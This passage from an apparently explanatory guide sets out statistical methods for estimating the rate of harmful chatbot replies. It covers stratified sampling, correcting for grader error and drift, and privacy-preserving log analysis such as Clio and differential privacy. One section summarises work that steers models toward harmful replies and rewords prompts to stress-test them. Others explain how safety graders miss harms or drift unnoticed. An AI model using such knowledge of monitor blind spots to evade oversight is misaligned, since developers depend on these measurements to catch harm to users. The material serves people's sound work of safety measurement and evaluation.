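Using more strata further reduces the number of conversations that need grading. Say the riskiest 630,000 of the unflagged conversations contain 60 of the 70 missed harmful replies, and the remaining 6.3 million contain 10. In theory, grading about 74,000 conversations would then be enough, including 28,000 from the lowest-risk group. But this calculation relies on the developer already knowing how little harm the lowest-risk group contains. If the developer doesn't know this and finds no harmful replies in those 28,000, the group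 could still contain about 670 a week. Better strata reduce the expected error, but the developer can only show that the lowest-risk group is safe by grading a large random sample of it.

The developer can also run several screens, such as a classifier that reads the chatbot's replies, another that looks for distress in the user's messages, and a search for known euphemisms. If two screens each caught 90% of harmful replies and their misses were unrelated, both would miss only seven of the 700. The misses are probably related, though, since a reply that is hard for one screen to recognise is often hard for another. Webber describes legal search trials that used the overlaps between competing searches as strata and sampled sparsely from the documents that no search had found. Some of the resulting intervals were very wide, and for one search the official style of calculation gave an upper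 limit of 107% for the share of relevant documents found.

### Several conversations from one user

The calculations so far treat every graded conversation as a separate piece of evidence. That is correct when the developer uses a simple random sample of conversations to estimate the rate in that week's log. It is wrong when the developer samples users and grades all of their conversations, as it might to estimate a rate per user. It can also be wrong when the developer wants to generalise to other users or later weeks.

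Suppose the developer draws 137,000 users and grades all their conversations, about 960,000 in total. If the 700 harmful replies go to 700 different people, the sample will include about 96 of those replies, and the margin is again ±20%. If 70 people receive 10 each, the developer still expects 96 harmful replies, but from only nine or ten people. The margin grows to about ±63% because the result depends heavily on whether the sample includes a few particular users.

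Statisticians measure this loss of precision with the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering increases the variance. As Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, explains, it is approximately

design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

where B is the number of conversations per user and ρ is the intraclass correlation, here the share of the variation that lies between users. Dividing the number of graded conversations by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, which then replaces n in the Wilson formula. With seven conversations per user and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.6, and 960,000 conversations are worth only 600,000.

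Setting B to the average number of conversations per user can make the design effect badly wrong if some people use the chatbot much more than others. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) cites earlier work that instead uses the *size-biased mean*, which averages B over conversations rather than users. Suppose 900,000 of the example service's users have two conversations a week and 100,000 have 52. The ordinary average is still seven, but the size-biased mean is 39 because most conversations belong to heavy users. With the same ρ, the design effect is then 4.8, which makes the interval more than twice as wide as it would be without clustering.

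The developer can also calculate the interval by bootstrapping, provided they redraw whole users instead of single conversations. In simulations with 20 people who each wrote about 30 texts, Anglin found that these intervals contained the true proportion 91.7% of the time. Redrawing texts within each person as well raised the figure to 94.7%. However, the simulated proportion was around 90%, so the results are weak evidence of how well either method works when the rate is 1 in 10,000. When there are very few harmful replies, ρ is also hard to estimate, and the developer should publish the number of affected users next to the interval.

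### The chance of a rare reply to a single prompt

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe reply 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely individual prompts are to get a harmful reply in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML.

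The researchers first showed that testing each prompt once misses most of the risk. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most likely next word, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on this test, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

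Sampling 10,000 replies to every prompt is expensive, so the researchers used *importance sampling*, which applies the logic of inverse-probability weighting to the model's replies. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations as it wrote, which made harmful replies more likely. They sampled replies from the unsafe version, had another model grade them, and weighted each harmful reply by

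(probability of that reply from the original model) / (probability of that reply from the unsafe version)

A harmful reply that is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version therefore counts as one-thousandth of a reply. The average over all sampled replies, with harmless ones counting as zero, estimates the original model's chance of a harmful reply. The method works badly if the two versions are too different, because a few replies then have huge weights. To keep the versions similar, the researchers blended the unsafe version with the original, or switched to the original after the first part of a reply.

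The estimates generally matched those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer replies. About 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The smallest estimates are harder to trust because 10,000 ordinary samples can't confirm a probability of one in several million.

Small changes in wording had large effects. A second model rewrote each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the worst rewrite.

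These methods are still new and can fail in ways that resemble the problem with unflagged conversations. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Some existing methods never found an input that triggered the event, so they estimated its probability as zero, while another tended to overestimate the rarest events. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) does not need an unsafe version of the model, because it samples from the original and concentrates on partly written replies that look informative.

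Even a perfect estimate for one prompt doesn't give the prevalence of harmful outputs in live use, which also depends on how often users send that prompt. Angell and colleagues used their estimates to predict the worst risk among prompts they had held back, but those prompts were rewrites of the same harmful requests, not a sample of what people type.

Some researchers define a distribution of prompts and estimate the rate over that. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, generated prompts by turning random numbers into sequences of word fragments, which let them compare models under the same conditions. They caution that the resulting probabilities do not estimate prevalence in deployment. Estimating prevalence requires a random sample of prompts from live traffic, and situations that are rare in that traffic will be just as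 rare in the sample.

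## Correct the count for grader mistakes

A language model usually does most of the grading, and it will sometimes be wrong. When the harm is rare, even a tiny error rate can produce more false flags than there are harmful replies.

### How an accurate grader gives a wrong rate

Suppose the example service uses a model grader with a *sensitivity* of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of harmful conversations, and a *specificity* of 99.9%, meaning it leaves 99.9% of harmless ones unflagged. Every week it flags 630 of the 700 harmful conversations. It also flags 0.1% of the 6,999,300 harmless ones, or 6,999. That makes 7,629 flags, or 0.109% of all conversations, almost eleven times the true rate. Only 8% of the flags are correct, a share called *precision* or *positive predictive value*.

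With sensitivity fixed at 90%, the result depends heavily on specificity:

| Specificity | Flags a week | Flagged rate as a multiple of the true rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 70,623 | 101 | 0.9% |
| 99.9% | 7,629 | 10.9 | 8% |
| 99.99% | 1,330 | 1.9 | 47% |
| 99.999% | 700 | 1.0 | 90% |

In the last row, the flagged rate is right only by luck, because 70 false flags make up for 70 missed replies.

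When harm is rare, misses distort the rate much less than false flags do. A grader that misses 10% of harmful replies lowers the count by 10%, however rare the harm is. False flags raise the count by roughly the false-positive rate divided by the true rate, so the percentage error grows without limit as the harm gets rarer. For this reason, Dobi and colleagues tune Pinterest's grading prompts to produce as few false flags as possible while keeping sensitivity above a minimum. Misses can outnumber false flags when harm is more common. A grader with 99.9% specificity and a 10% miss rate would undercount any harm that occurred in more than about 1% of conversations.

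### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the developer knows how often the grader errs, it can work backwards from the flagged rate to the true one. Some flags come from harmful conversations and the rest from harmless ones, so

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

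true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the example service, the corrected rate is (0.0010899 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0000899 / 0.899 = 0.01%, which is the true rate.

However, a tiny error in the assumed specificity can make the corrected rate badly wrong. If the developer believes the specificity is 99.9% but it is really 99.89%, the grader flags about 700 more harmless conversations a week than the developer expects, and the formula doesn't subtract them. The corrected rate is then 0.021%, about twice the true rate. If the specificity is really 99.91%, the corrected rate is slightly below zero. An error in the assumed sensitivity matters far less. If the sensitivity is really 80% instead of 90%, the corrected rate is only 11% too low.

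Correction can make a large difference even for much more common events. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) adjusted a language model's labels on 2,977 British police incident logs. The adjustment lowered the share of incidents with signs of mental ill health from 29.4% to 22.9% and the share with signs of homelessness from 9.7% to 2.9%.

When the grader flags nothing, the formula gives zero or a negative number whatever the true rate is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model that checked automated transaction agents in live use and caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. In one part of the data, it raised no flags. The paper concludes that a near-zero flag rate from such a grader is uninformative. It also warns against combining its one-in-five figure, which counts kinds of defect, with the flag rate, which counts turns. A developer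 that publishes a rate per conversation likewise needs the grader's sensitivity per conversation.

### How uncertainty about the grader enters the interval

In practice, the developer estimates sensitivity and specificity from a *validation set*, conversations that both people and the model have graded. A confidence interval that treats these estimates as exact will be too narrow. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

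[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + θ² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²

Here p is the flagged rate, θ the corrected rate, se the sensitivity and sp the specificity. The model graded n conversations, and the validation set contains m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful ones. The 95% interval is roughly the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments that make the interval more reliable when the validation set is small.

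Suppose people at the example service validate the grader on 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless conversations. Uncertainty about sensitivity adds a margin of only about 6.5% of the rate, but the margin from uncertainty about specificity is nearly seven times the rate. The interval runs from zero to about 0.079%, or 5,500 harmful replies a week.

To bring the margin down to ±20%, people would have to grade about 12 million harmless conversations, even if the flagged rate were known exactly. That is more than the service handles in a week. Without any model, they could get the same margin by grading 960,000 random conversations. For a harm this rare, the Rogan-Gladen correction with this grader is much worse than not using the grader. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites earlier work in epidemiology showing that corrected estimates can be further from the truth,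 on average, than uncorrected ones.

The developer can also calculate the interval by bootstrapping. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether pairs of peer-review comments made similar points. In a validation set, the model had correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers redrew the papers, the sensitivity and the specificity, then applied the correction again. The spread of the results reflects uncertainty from all three.

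Simple redrawing fails if the grader made no mistakes in validation, because every redraw then gives a specificity of 100%. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancies recorded in police crash reports, had this problem, with no false positives among 27 true negatives. The study therefore drew the specificity from the range of values consistent with those 27 results, which by the rule of three includes false-positive rates up to about 11%. The example service would need 3,000 harmless conversations without a false flag to show that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%, and even a rate of 0.1% would produce 7,000 false flags a week.

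### Combining human labels with model labels

Another approach doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The model grades everything, people grade a random subset, and the developer uses the subset to measure how much the model overcounts or undercounts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) call this *prediction-powered inference*, in a paper of the same name. For a rate, the formula is

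estimated rate = share of all conversations the model flags − (share of the subset the model flags − share of the subset people find harmful)

For a much more common fault, such as excessive flattery, the model might flag 14% of all 7 million conversations. People grade 1,000 conversations chosen at random from all 7 million and find the fault in 105, while the model flags 145 of the same 1,000. The model overcounts by 4 percentage points in this sample, so the corrected estimate is 14% minus 4 points, or 10%. If people and the model disagreed on 60 of the 1,000, the margin of error is ±1.5 points. The human labels alone would give an estimate of 10.5%, with a margin of ±1.9 points.

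The margin narrows because the model's labels explain part of the variation between conversations, so people only have to measure the rest. PPI++, a tuned version, gives the model's labels less weight when they are less informative, and would reduce the margin here to about ±1.3 points.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on people's votes for the better of two chatbot replies. PPI++ gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 percentage points wide, while the Rogan-Gladen correction gave intervals 76 to 96 points wide. But the true rates in this comparison were close to 50%, and PPI++'s advantage over using human labels alone mostly disappears when the event is rare.

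*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) explains why. The share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between the model's labels and the human ones, and no other way of combining the two sets of labels can save more. For rare events, the squared correlation is close to sensitivity times precision. At the example service, sensitivity is 90% and precision is 8%, so the saving is about 7%, and people would still have to grade about 890,000 conversations instead of 960,000. The untuned formula would require 9.7 million, because the model makes about ten times as many mistakes as there are harmful replies. The saving from PPI++ would rise to 43% if the model's specificity were 99.99%, and to 81% if it were 99.999%.

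PPI++ also uses the human labels to estimate how much weight to give the model's labels. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, because of this step, PPI++ beats human labels alone only above a minimum sample size, and does slightly worse if the model's labels are uncorrelated with the truth. A human-labeled subset with only a handful of harmful replies is a poor basis for estimating the weight.

### Finding the harmful replies that the grader missed

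A better use of people's time is to read the flags. At one minute each, the 7,629 flags would take about 127 hours. People would find the 630 harmful ones, so the developer would no longer need to know the specificity. Dividing 630 by the sensitivity of 90% gives a corrected count of 700. This is the stratified design from the previous section, with the model's flags as the high-risk group, and it leaves sensitivity as the main unknown.

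Estimating sensitivity requires checking a large random sample of the unflagged traffic, because that traffic contains the 70 missed replies. Checking the flagged replies can't measure it. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examined a language model that labelled job advertisements as offering remote work. The model's labels passed a precision check, but it had missed between half and three-quarters of the remote jobs, depending on the group of advertisements.

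*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) proposes a way to find misses while reading fewer records. The developer divides the records into strata and, within each stratum, uses risk scores to favour the records on which the model is most likely to be wrong. The strata limit how much poor risk scores can worsen the estimate.

If developers plant harmful replies that they wrote themselves, the share the grader catches may differ from the share of real ones it catches. Planted replies test only the kinds of harm that their writers thought of, and the grader's designers probably thought of them too. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026), which concerns models that look for errors in biomedical text, warns that catching planted errors is different from catching real ones. Researchers can count the extra errors that reviewers find as the model's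 misses only if the search was documented and sufficiently complete.

Human reviewers also make mistakes, and these matter most in unflagged traffic. Suppose reviewers read 300,000 unflagged conversations, which contain about three harmful replies, and wrongly mark one in 10,000 harmless ones as harmful. They would report about 33 misses, 30 of them false. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent miss without knowing the first verdict. *Counting the Uncounted* makes a similar point about sampling weights. If the researchers had drawn only 15 reports from one large group, a single misread report would have counted more than 300 times and dominated the estimate.

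### Why error rates from a balanced test set do not transfer

Developers often test graders on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. With 1,000 of each, the example service's grader would flag 900 harmful conversations and one harmless one, for a precision of 99.9%. The same grader has a precision of 8% in live traffic, because a much smaller share of those conversations are harmful.

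In principle, a grader's sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how common harmful outputs are. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction stays unbiased when harmful outputs are more common in the validation set than in live traffic, provided the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity in both. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased in that situation, because it assumes the grader overestimates the rate of harmful outputs by the same amount in both.

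The proviso often fails because the harmless examples in a test set are not typical harmless conversations. Suppose the developer takes them from conversations about grief and depression, and the grader wrongly flags 5% of them. If such conversations make up 2% of live traffic and the grader never errs on the rest, its specificity is 99.9% in live use but 95% on the test set. Correcting with 95% gives a harmful-output rate of about −5.8%. If the harmless examples are all about homework and recipes, the test might give a specificity of 100%, and the corrected rate would be twelve times the true rate.

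Pinterest avoids this by drawing its validation items from the same random sample as the items it measures, using the same weights. Dobi and colleagues normally report the uncorrected rate internally. They apply the correction when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the model's disagreement with people approaches the smallest change they want to detect. At the example service, the false-positive rate is more than nine-tenths of the measured rate.

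### When the grader or the chatbot changes

Suppose the developer rewords the grader's instructions, and its specificity rises from 99.9% to 99.95%. Flags fall from 7,629 to 4,130 a week, so harm appears to fall by 46% although the chatbot hasn't changed. Changing the grader's underlying model can have larger effects. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, Gemini 3.1 Pro's sensitivity on an expert-labelled test set was 18 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's, but its false-positive rate was also six points higher.

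A provider can also change the model behind a grader without announcing it. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labelled examples, or *anchors*, and having the current grader rescore them regularly. The anchors never change, so a shift in their scores must come from the grader. Li tested this on quality scores for replies and summaries, using 200 anchors and rescoring one anchor for every five live items. The method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors rescored a quarter as often, it detected the switch in only four of 60 runs on each dataset.

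Li also tested a common way to watch for drift, which is to repeat a significance test every time a new score arrives. On the first dataset, this raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed, because each repetition is another chance to be wrong. Li's method, which uses a test designed for continuous checking, had a false-alarm rate of 3%.

Anchors would be less sensitive to the small changes that matter for rare harms. A rise in the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.11% doubles the example service's corrected rate, but 200 ordinary harmless anchors would probably produce no false flags before or after the rise. When the developer knows the grader is changing, it can run the old and new versions on the same week's conversations and have people read the ones where the two versions disagree. Dobi and colleagues keep the model version fixed where they can, and periodically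 relabel old data when policies change. If the rate suddenly rises, they regrade the same items and send the most influential flags to experts before accepting that the rise is real.

A new chatbot can make estimates incomparable with earlier ones even if the grader stays the same. Fiedler tested how well model graders could judge whether two chatbots had answered exam questions correctly, measured as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect grader scores 1 and one that guesses scores 0. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's. Fiedler found that applying a grader's error rates on one chatbot to another can reverse which chatbot appears better. The developer therefore needs new validation data after a major update to the chatbot, for example if the new version writes more warmly and the grader misclassifies warmth as agreement.

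### Validating a grader without reading live conversations

All this validation requires people to read users' conversations, often about suicide or abuse. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, published by a Microsoft team in November 2026 (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), proposes a way to avoid doing so routinely. The team's graders look for eight risky features in a chatbot's replies, including claims of consciousness, encouragement to replace human relationships and promises of unconditional agreement, instead of trying to detect whether a user was harmed.

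The team defined each of the eight behaviours and used a language model to generate prompts likely to provoke it. Other models produced 47,062 replies to these prompts. A model then checked each reply for all eight behaviours, voting three times on each. This gave 373,873 usable labels, of which 2.7% were positive. One person labelled a targeted selection of 644 replies, and 92.4% of the individual labels matched the model's.

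The best grader was a *cascade*. A classifier that takes little compute picks out suspicious replies, and a language model makes the final decision on those. On human-labelled replies the team had held back, the cascade averaged 86% precision and 76% sensitivity. It needed 73% fewer language-model calls than grading every reply that way, and 97% fewer on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

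The cascade's accuracy varied on conversations from other sources. People upheld 97% of its flags on a small public set of conversations linked to delusions, but only about 76% on excerpts from the companion app Replika. On the Replika excerpts, the language model alone flagged 27% of replies for claiming a physical body. Most of those replies contained role-play stage directions, which the team had deliberately left out of the synthetic data.

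On a random sample of WildChat conversations, the share of replies with at least one flag ranged from 0.4% to 3.8%, depending on the grader. Akpinar and colleagues report 0.4% for the language model alone and 1.5% for the cascade, which is odd because the cascade should flag only replies that the language model also flags. The nearly tenfold range on the same replies shows that a flag rate is a poor measure of prevalence. They acknowledge that they can't estimate sensitivity or prevalence on these outside datasets, because people checked only flagged replies.

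They nevertheless suggest that developers can validate a grader before launch on synthetic and public conversations instead of having people routinely review live ones. This is better for privacy, and such tests can eliminate bad graders and expose problems like the stage directions. But they warn that developers should not assume a grader's calibration, the match between its scores and the actual chance that a flag is right, will carry over to live traffic. This seriously limits prevalence estimates, because an error of 0.01 percentage points in specificity is enough to double the example service's corrected rate, and no synthetic dataset is likely to match live traffic that closely. A developer that follows the proposal can track the flagged rate as long as the grader, the chatbot and the users stay much the same. To turn that into a rate of harmful outputs, people still have to read some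 live conversations, both flagged and unflagged.

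## Analyse chat logs while protecting privacy

Grading stored conversations means processing what people have told a chatbot about their illnesses, debts and suicidal thoughts. *Privacy-preserving log analysis* is meant to measure what happens in those conversations while releasing only aggregate results and limiting who reads the text. The two risks are that a published result may reveal something about one user and that staff may read conversations they don't need to read.

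### How Clio works

Anthropic built a system called Clio to study how people use Claude, with language models doing nearly all of the reading. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the steps:

1. A small language model reads each sampled conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details. Ordinary code records simple attributes, such as the number of turns.
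2. Another model turns each description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into groups, or *clusters*.
3. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the descriptions in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again leaving out private information.
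5. A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information. Clio arranges the rest in a hierarchy for staff to browse.

At 2024 prices, a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so the example service could process a week's log for around $3,400.

To test the clusters, Tamkin and colleagues generated about 19,500 artificial chats on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio matched 94% of them to the right topic. It matched 84% correctly in a similar set of chats about worrying subjects, such as making illegal drugs. Staff also read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the model's summaries accurate.

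In a check of 5,000 real conversations, a language model found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries of single conversations and none of the cluster summaries. The model had classified 98% of a test set correctly.

Some of these protections apply only to research. When Anthropic uses Clio to find people who break its rules, it skips the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

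Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations and received only aggregate results. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published clusters and failed. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster sizes substantially. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, recovered private medical details from artificial chats in a local copy of Clio, and they dispute that the Imperial audit rules out such an attack.

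### Clustering finds harms and classification counts them

Clustering can reveal kinds of harm that nobody thought to look for. Clio grouped many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found coordinated abuse across the accounts. Clio also helped staff discover that Anthropic's safety classifiers often missed sexually explicit text when a user asked to have it translated.

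However, the size of a cluster doesn't measure how common a harmful output is. Suppose the example service runs Clio on 250,000 conversations, grouped by what the user asked for, and about 25 of them contain a reply that encourages self-harm. Half of those 25 are with people in distress and would probably land in a cluster titled something like "seek emotional support", where 95% of conversations contain no harmful reply. The developer could instead group conversations by what the chatbot did, but even if all 25 ended up in one cluster, a minimum cluster size of 50 would remove it.

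Anthropic's appendix gives other reasons for caution. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. The prompts encourage the model to describe harm clearly, so a cluster's title may fit its worst conversations better than its typical ones. If asked what went wrong in each conversation, the model will name a problem even where there was none.

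Manual checks in 2024 found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in their cluster. That error rate is 300 times the rate of harm at the example service, and the checks covered only topics, not judgements about the chatbot's behaviour. Anthropic strongly recommends against using clusters to measure how often something happens, and advises researchers to use classifiers with fixed categories instead.

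Like the model grader in the previous section, such a classifier applies the same question to every conversation, and the possible answers must include "no". The developer then corrects the share of "yes" answers for the classifier's mistakes to get a prevalence, which clustering can't provide.

The sample also has to match the rate's denominator. Tamkin and colleagues sampled conversations directly for some analyses, but for others they sampled Claude's replies and kept the conversations containing them, which favours long conversations. Suppose harmful conversations at the example service averaged 40 replies instead of the usual 10. Sampling by reply would then put the share of harmful conversations at about 0.04%, four times the true rate.

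The two methods work well together. A developer can cluster the conversations that a classifier flagged to see what they have in common. An unexpected cluster in the general traffic may also reveal a new kind of harm that the developer needs to define and count.

### Differential privacy

Minimum cluster sizes and redaction make leaks less likely, but they don't set a limit on how much a result can reveal. Even simple percentages can expose a small group. Anthropic's appendix gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, with 70% showing low frustration and 29% medium. The system hides the "high" category because it is too small, but anyone can work out that it contains one conversation.

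*Differential privacy* does set a limit. Imagine two versions of a log that are identical except that one of them lacks a particular person's data. A method of producing results is differentially private if, for every possible result,

probability with the person's data ≤ e^ε × probability without it

and the same holds with the two versions swapped. Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is a number that the developer chooses. A smaller ε gives more privacy. With an ε of 0.1, one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.1. With an ε of 1 the factor is 2.7, and with an ε of 10 it is about 22,000, which is hardly a protection at all.

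The usual way to publish a count is to add random noise from a *Laplace distribution*, in which the probability density of noise x is

(ε/2) × e^(−ε|x|)

Noise near zero is most likely, and its likelihood falls by a factor of e^ε with each step of 1 away from zero. If one person's data can change the true count by at most 1, it can change the probability of any published number by at most that factor, as the definition requires. The noise falls within ±3/ε about 95% of the time.

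Privacy loss adds up over repeated releases. If the same people use the service all year and the developer publishes a count every week with an ε of 1, the guarantee for the whole year has an ε of 52.

### One total or a thousand cells

Suppose the example service counts the users who received a harmful reply this week, with each user counted once. The 700 replies went to 700 different people, and ε is 1. The developer can publish one total, or it can split the total by 50 countries and 20 topics into 1,000 cells that average 0.7 users each:

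| Published number | True value | Margin from noise | Margin as a share of the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly total | 700 | ±3 | 0.4% |
| One country-and-topic cell | 0.7 on average | ±3 | 430% |
| Total from adding up all 1,000 noisy cells | 700 | ±88 | 13% |

The noise barely affects the total but heavily distorts the counts in individual cells. If the 700 users were spread over the cells at random, about 77 cells would show a count above 3, and in about 58 of those the true count would be 2 or fewer. Most of the apparent hotspots a regulator investigated would therefore be products of the noise.

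Replacing the cells' negative numbers with zero makes their sum less accurate, because it removes downward errors and keeps upward ones. The cells would then add up to about 1,020 instead of 700. The developer should publish the total separately and divide it into fewer cells. Ten cells averaging 70 users would each have a margin of about 4%.

To capture repeated harm, the developer could count up to 10 harmful replies per user. This would require 10 times as much noise, and the margin on the total would be ±30, which is still only about 4%.

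Noise adds more error to the estimate when the developer grades only a sample. In the efficient design from the section on sampling, people grade 109,000 unflagged conversations, and each harmful reply they find represents about 64 in the weekly total. Noise of ±3 on the sample count therefore becomes about ±190 on the total. Keeping secret which conversations were sampled gives users some extra protection, so the developer could cut the margin to about ±40 for the same ε.

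When every conversation is counted, differential privacy adds far less error than the grader does. The model grader in the previous section wrongly flagged 6,999 harmless conversations a week, while the noise added for privacy would change the count by about three.

### Differentially private summaries

Noise is harder to add to a written summary than to a number. *Urania*, a system from Google (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), avoids this problem by not showing the conversations to the model that writes the final summaries. It clusters the conversations with a differentially private version of k-means, adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops the small ones. A language model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes each summary using only the most common keywords.

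Clio's privacy depends on models following instructions to leave out private details. Urania's privacy guarantee holds even if the model chooses keywords badly, because each conversation can affect only a few counts and noise added to those counts masks its effect.

Protecting privacy this way loses detail. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public set of chats and compared its topics with those from a simplified copy of Clio. Urania covered 72% of those topics at its loosest privacy setting and 8% at its strictest, while the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even at the strictest setting, the ε values of the separate steps add up to about 5, which allows adding or removing one record to change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to about 148. The researchers couldn't tell which topics had disappeared. Rare topics are the most likely to disappear, which would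 make the system a poor way to search for rare harms.

Urania's privacy guarantee also applies per conversation rather than per user. If a user discussed the same illness in seven conversations, ε rises from 5 to 35, which means weaker protection.

Google has since used Urania on real traffic. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies it to conversations where people asked for images or image edits. *SHIP* (2026) presents a newer differentially private system and notes that earlier work mostly released noisy counts for one attribute at a time. Combining attributes is harder because it produces small cells like those in the example above.

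This noise doesn't protect the raw conversations, which stay on the developer's servers. Liu and colleagues suggest combining their method with others, including *local differential privacy*, in which each user's device adds noise before sending anything. That would reduce accuracy far more. In the simplest version, with an ε of 1, each device reports whether its user received a harmful reply, giving the true answer 73% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. With 1 million users, the margin of error on the total would be about ±1,900, so the developer couldn't distinguish 700 affected users from none.

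### What summaries and redacted logs reveal

Researchers can test for leaks by planting identifying strings, or *canaries*, in conversations and looking for them in the published summaries. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics and planted canaries, such as fake email addresses and phone numbers, in about 60% of them. A program clustered the conversations and summarised each cluster by quoting examples from it. Each summary quoted so few conversations that only 51 of the 1,835 planted canaries leaked, but 50 of the 52 clusters that contained canaries had at least one in their summary.

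Mehta then dropped clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and automatically redacted anything that looked like an identifier. No canaries leaked, and the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

Neither result applies directly to a system like Clio. The summaries leaked so much because Mehta designed them to quote users, whereas Clio's models paraphrase. The defences' perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the redaction rules included patterns that matched the canaries. A summary that described somebody without naming them would have passed the test.

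Removing identifiers from whole conversations still leaves a lot of personal information in them. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users directly stated personal details such as their age, gender or religion. They then used an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to infer each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages.

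The model's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and has a maximum of 1, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. When the model settled on the right country or gender, it typically needed only the first 5% of the person's history. Some of the guesses were easy, since most Brazilians can be recognised by their use of Portuguese. Country and gender alone don't identify someone, but they help anyone who already has other clues.

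The mistakes followed stereotypes. The model classified 165 of the 360 women as men, often because they had discussed technical subjects. It placed nearly half of the Pakistani users in other countries, and it identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over as being in that age group.

Such mistakes would also distort harm rates for different groups. A developer that doesn't know its users' gender might have a model infer it and then publish separate rates for men and women. With errors like these, nearly half of the harmful replies to women could be counted in the rate for men.

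### When people read the conversations

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, September 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts and sometimes whole conversations. The contractors rate and criticise the replies, partly to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. They don't see usernames, and OpenAI said it tries to remove personal information before they see the text, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

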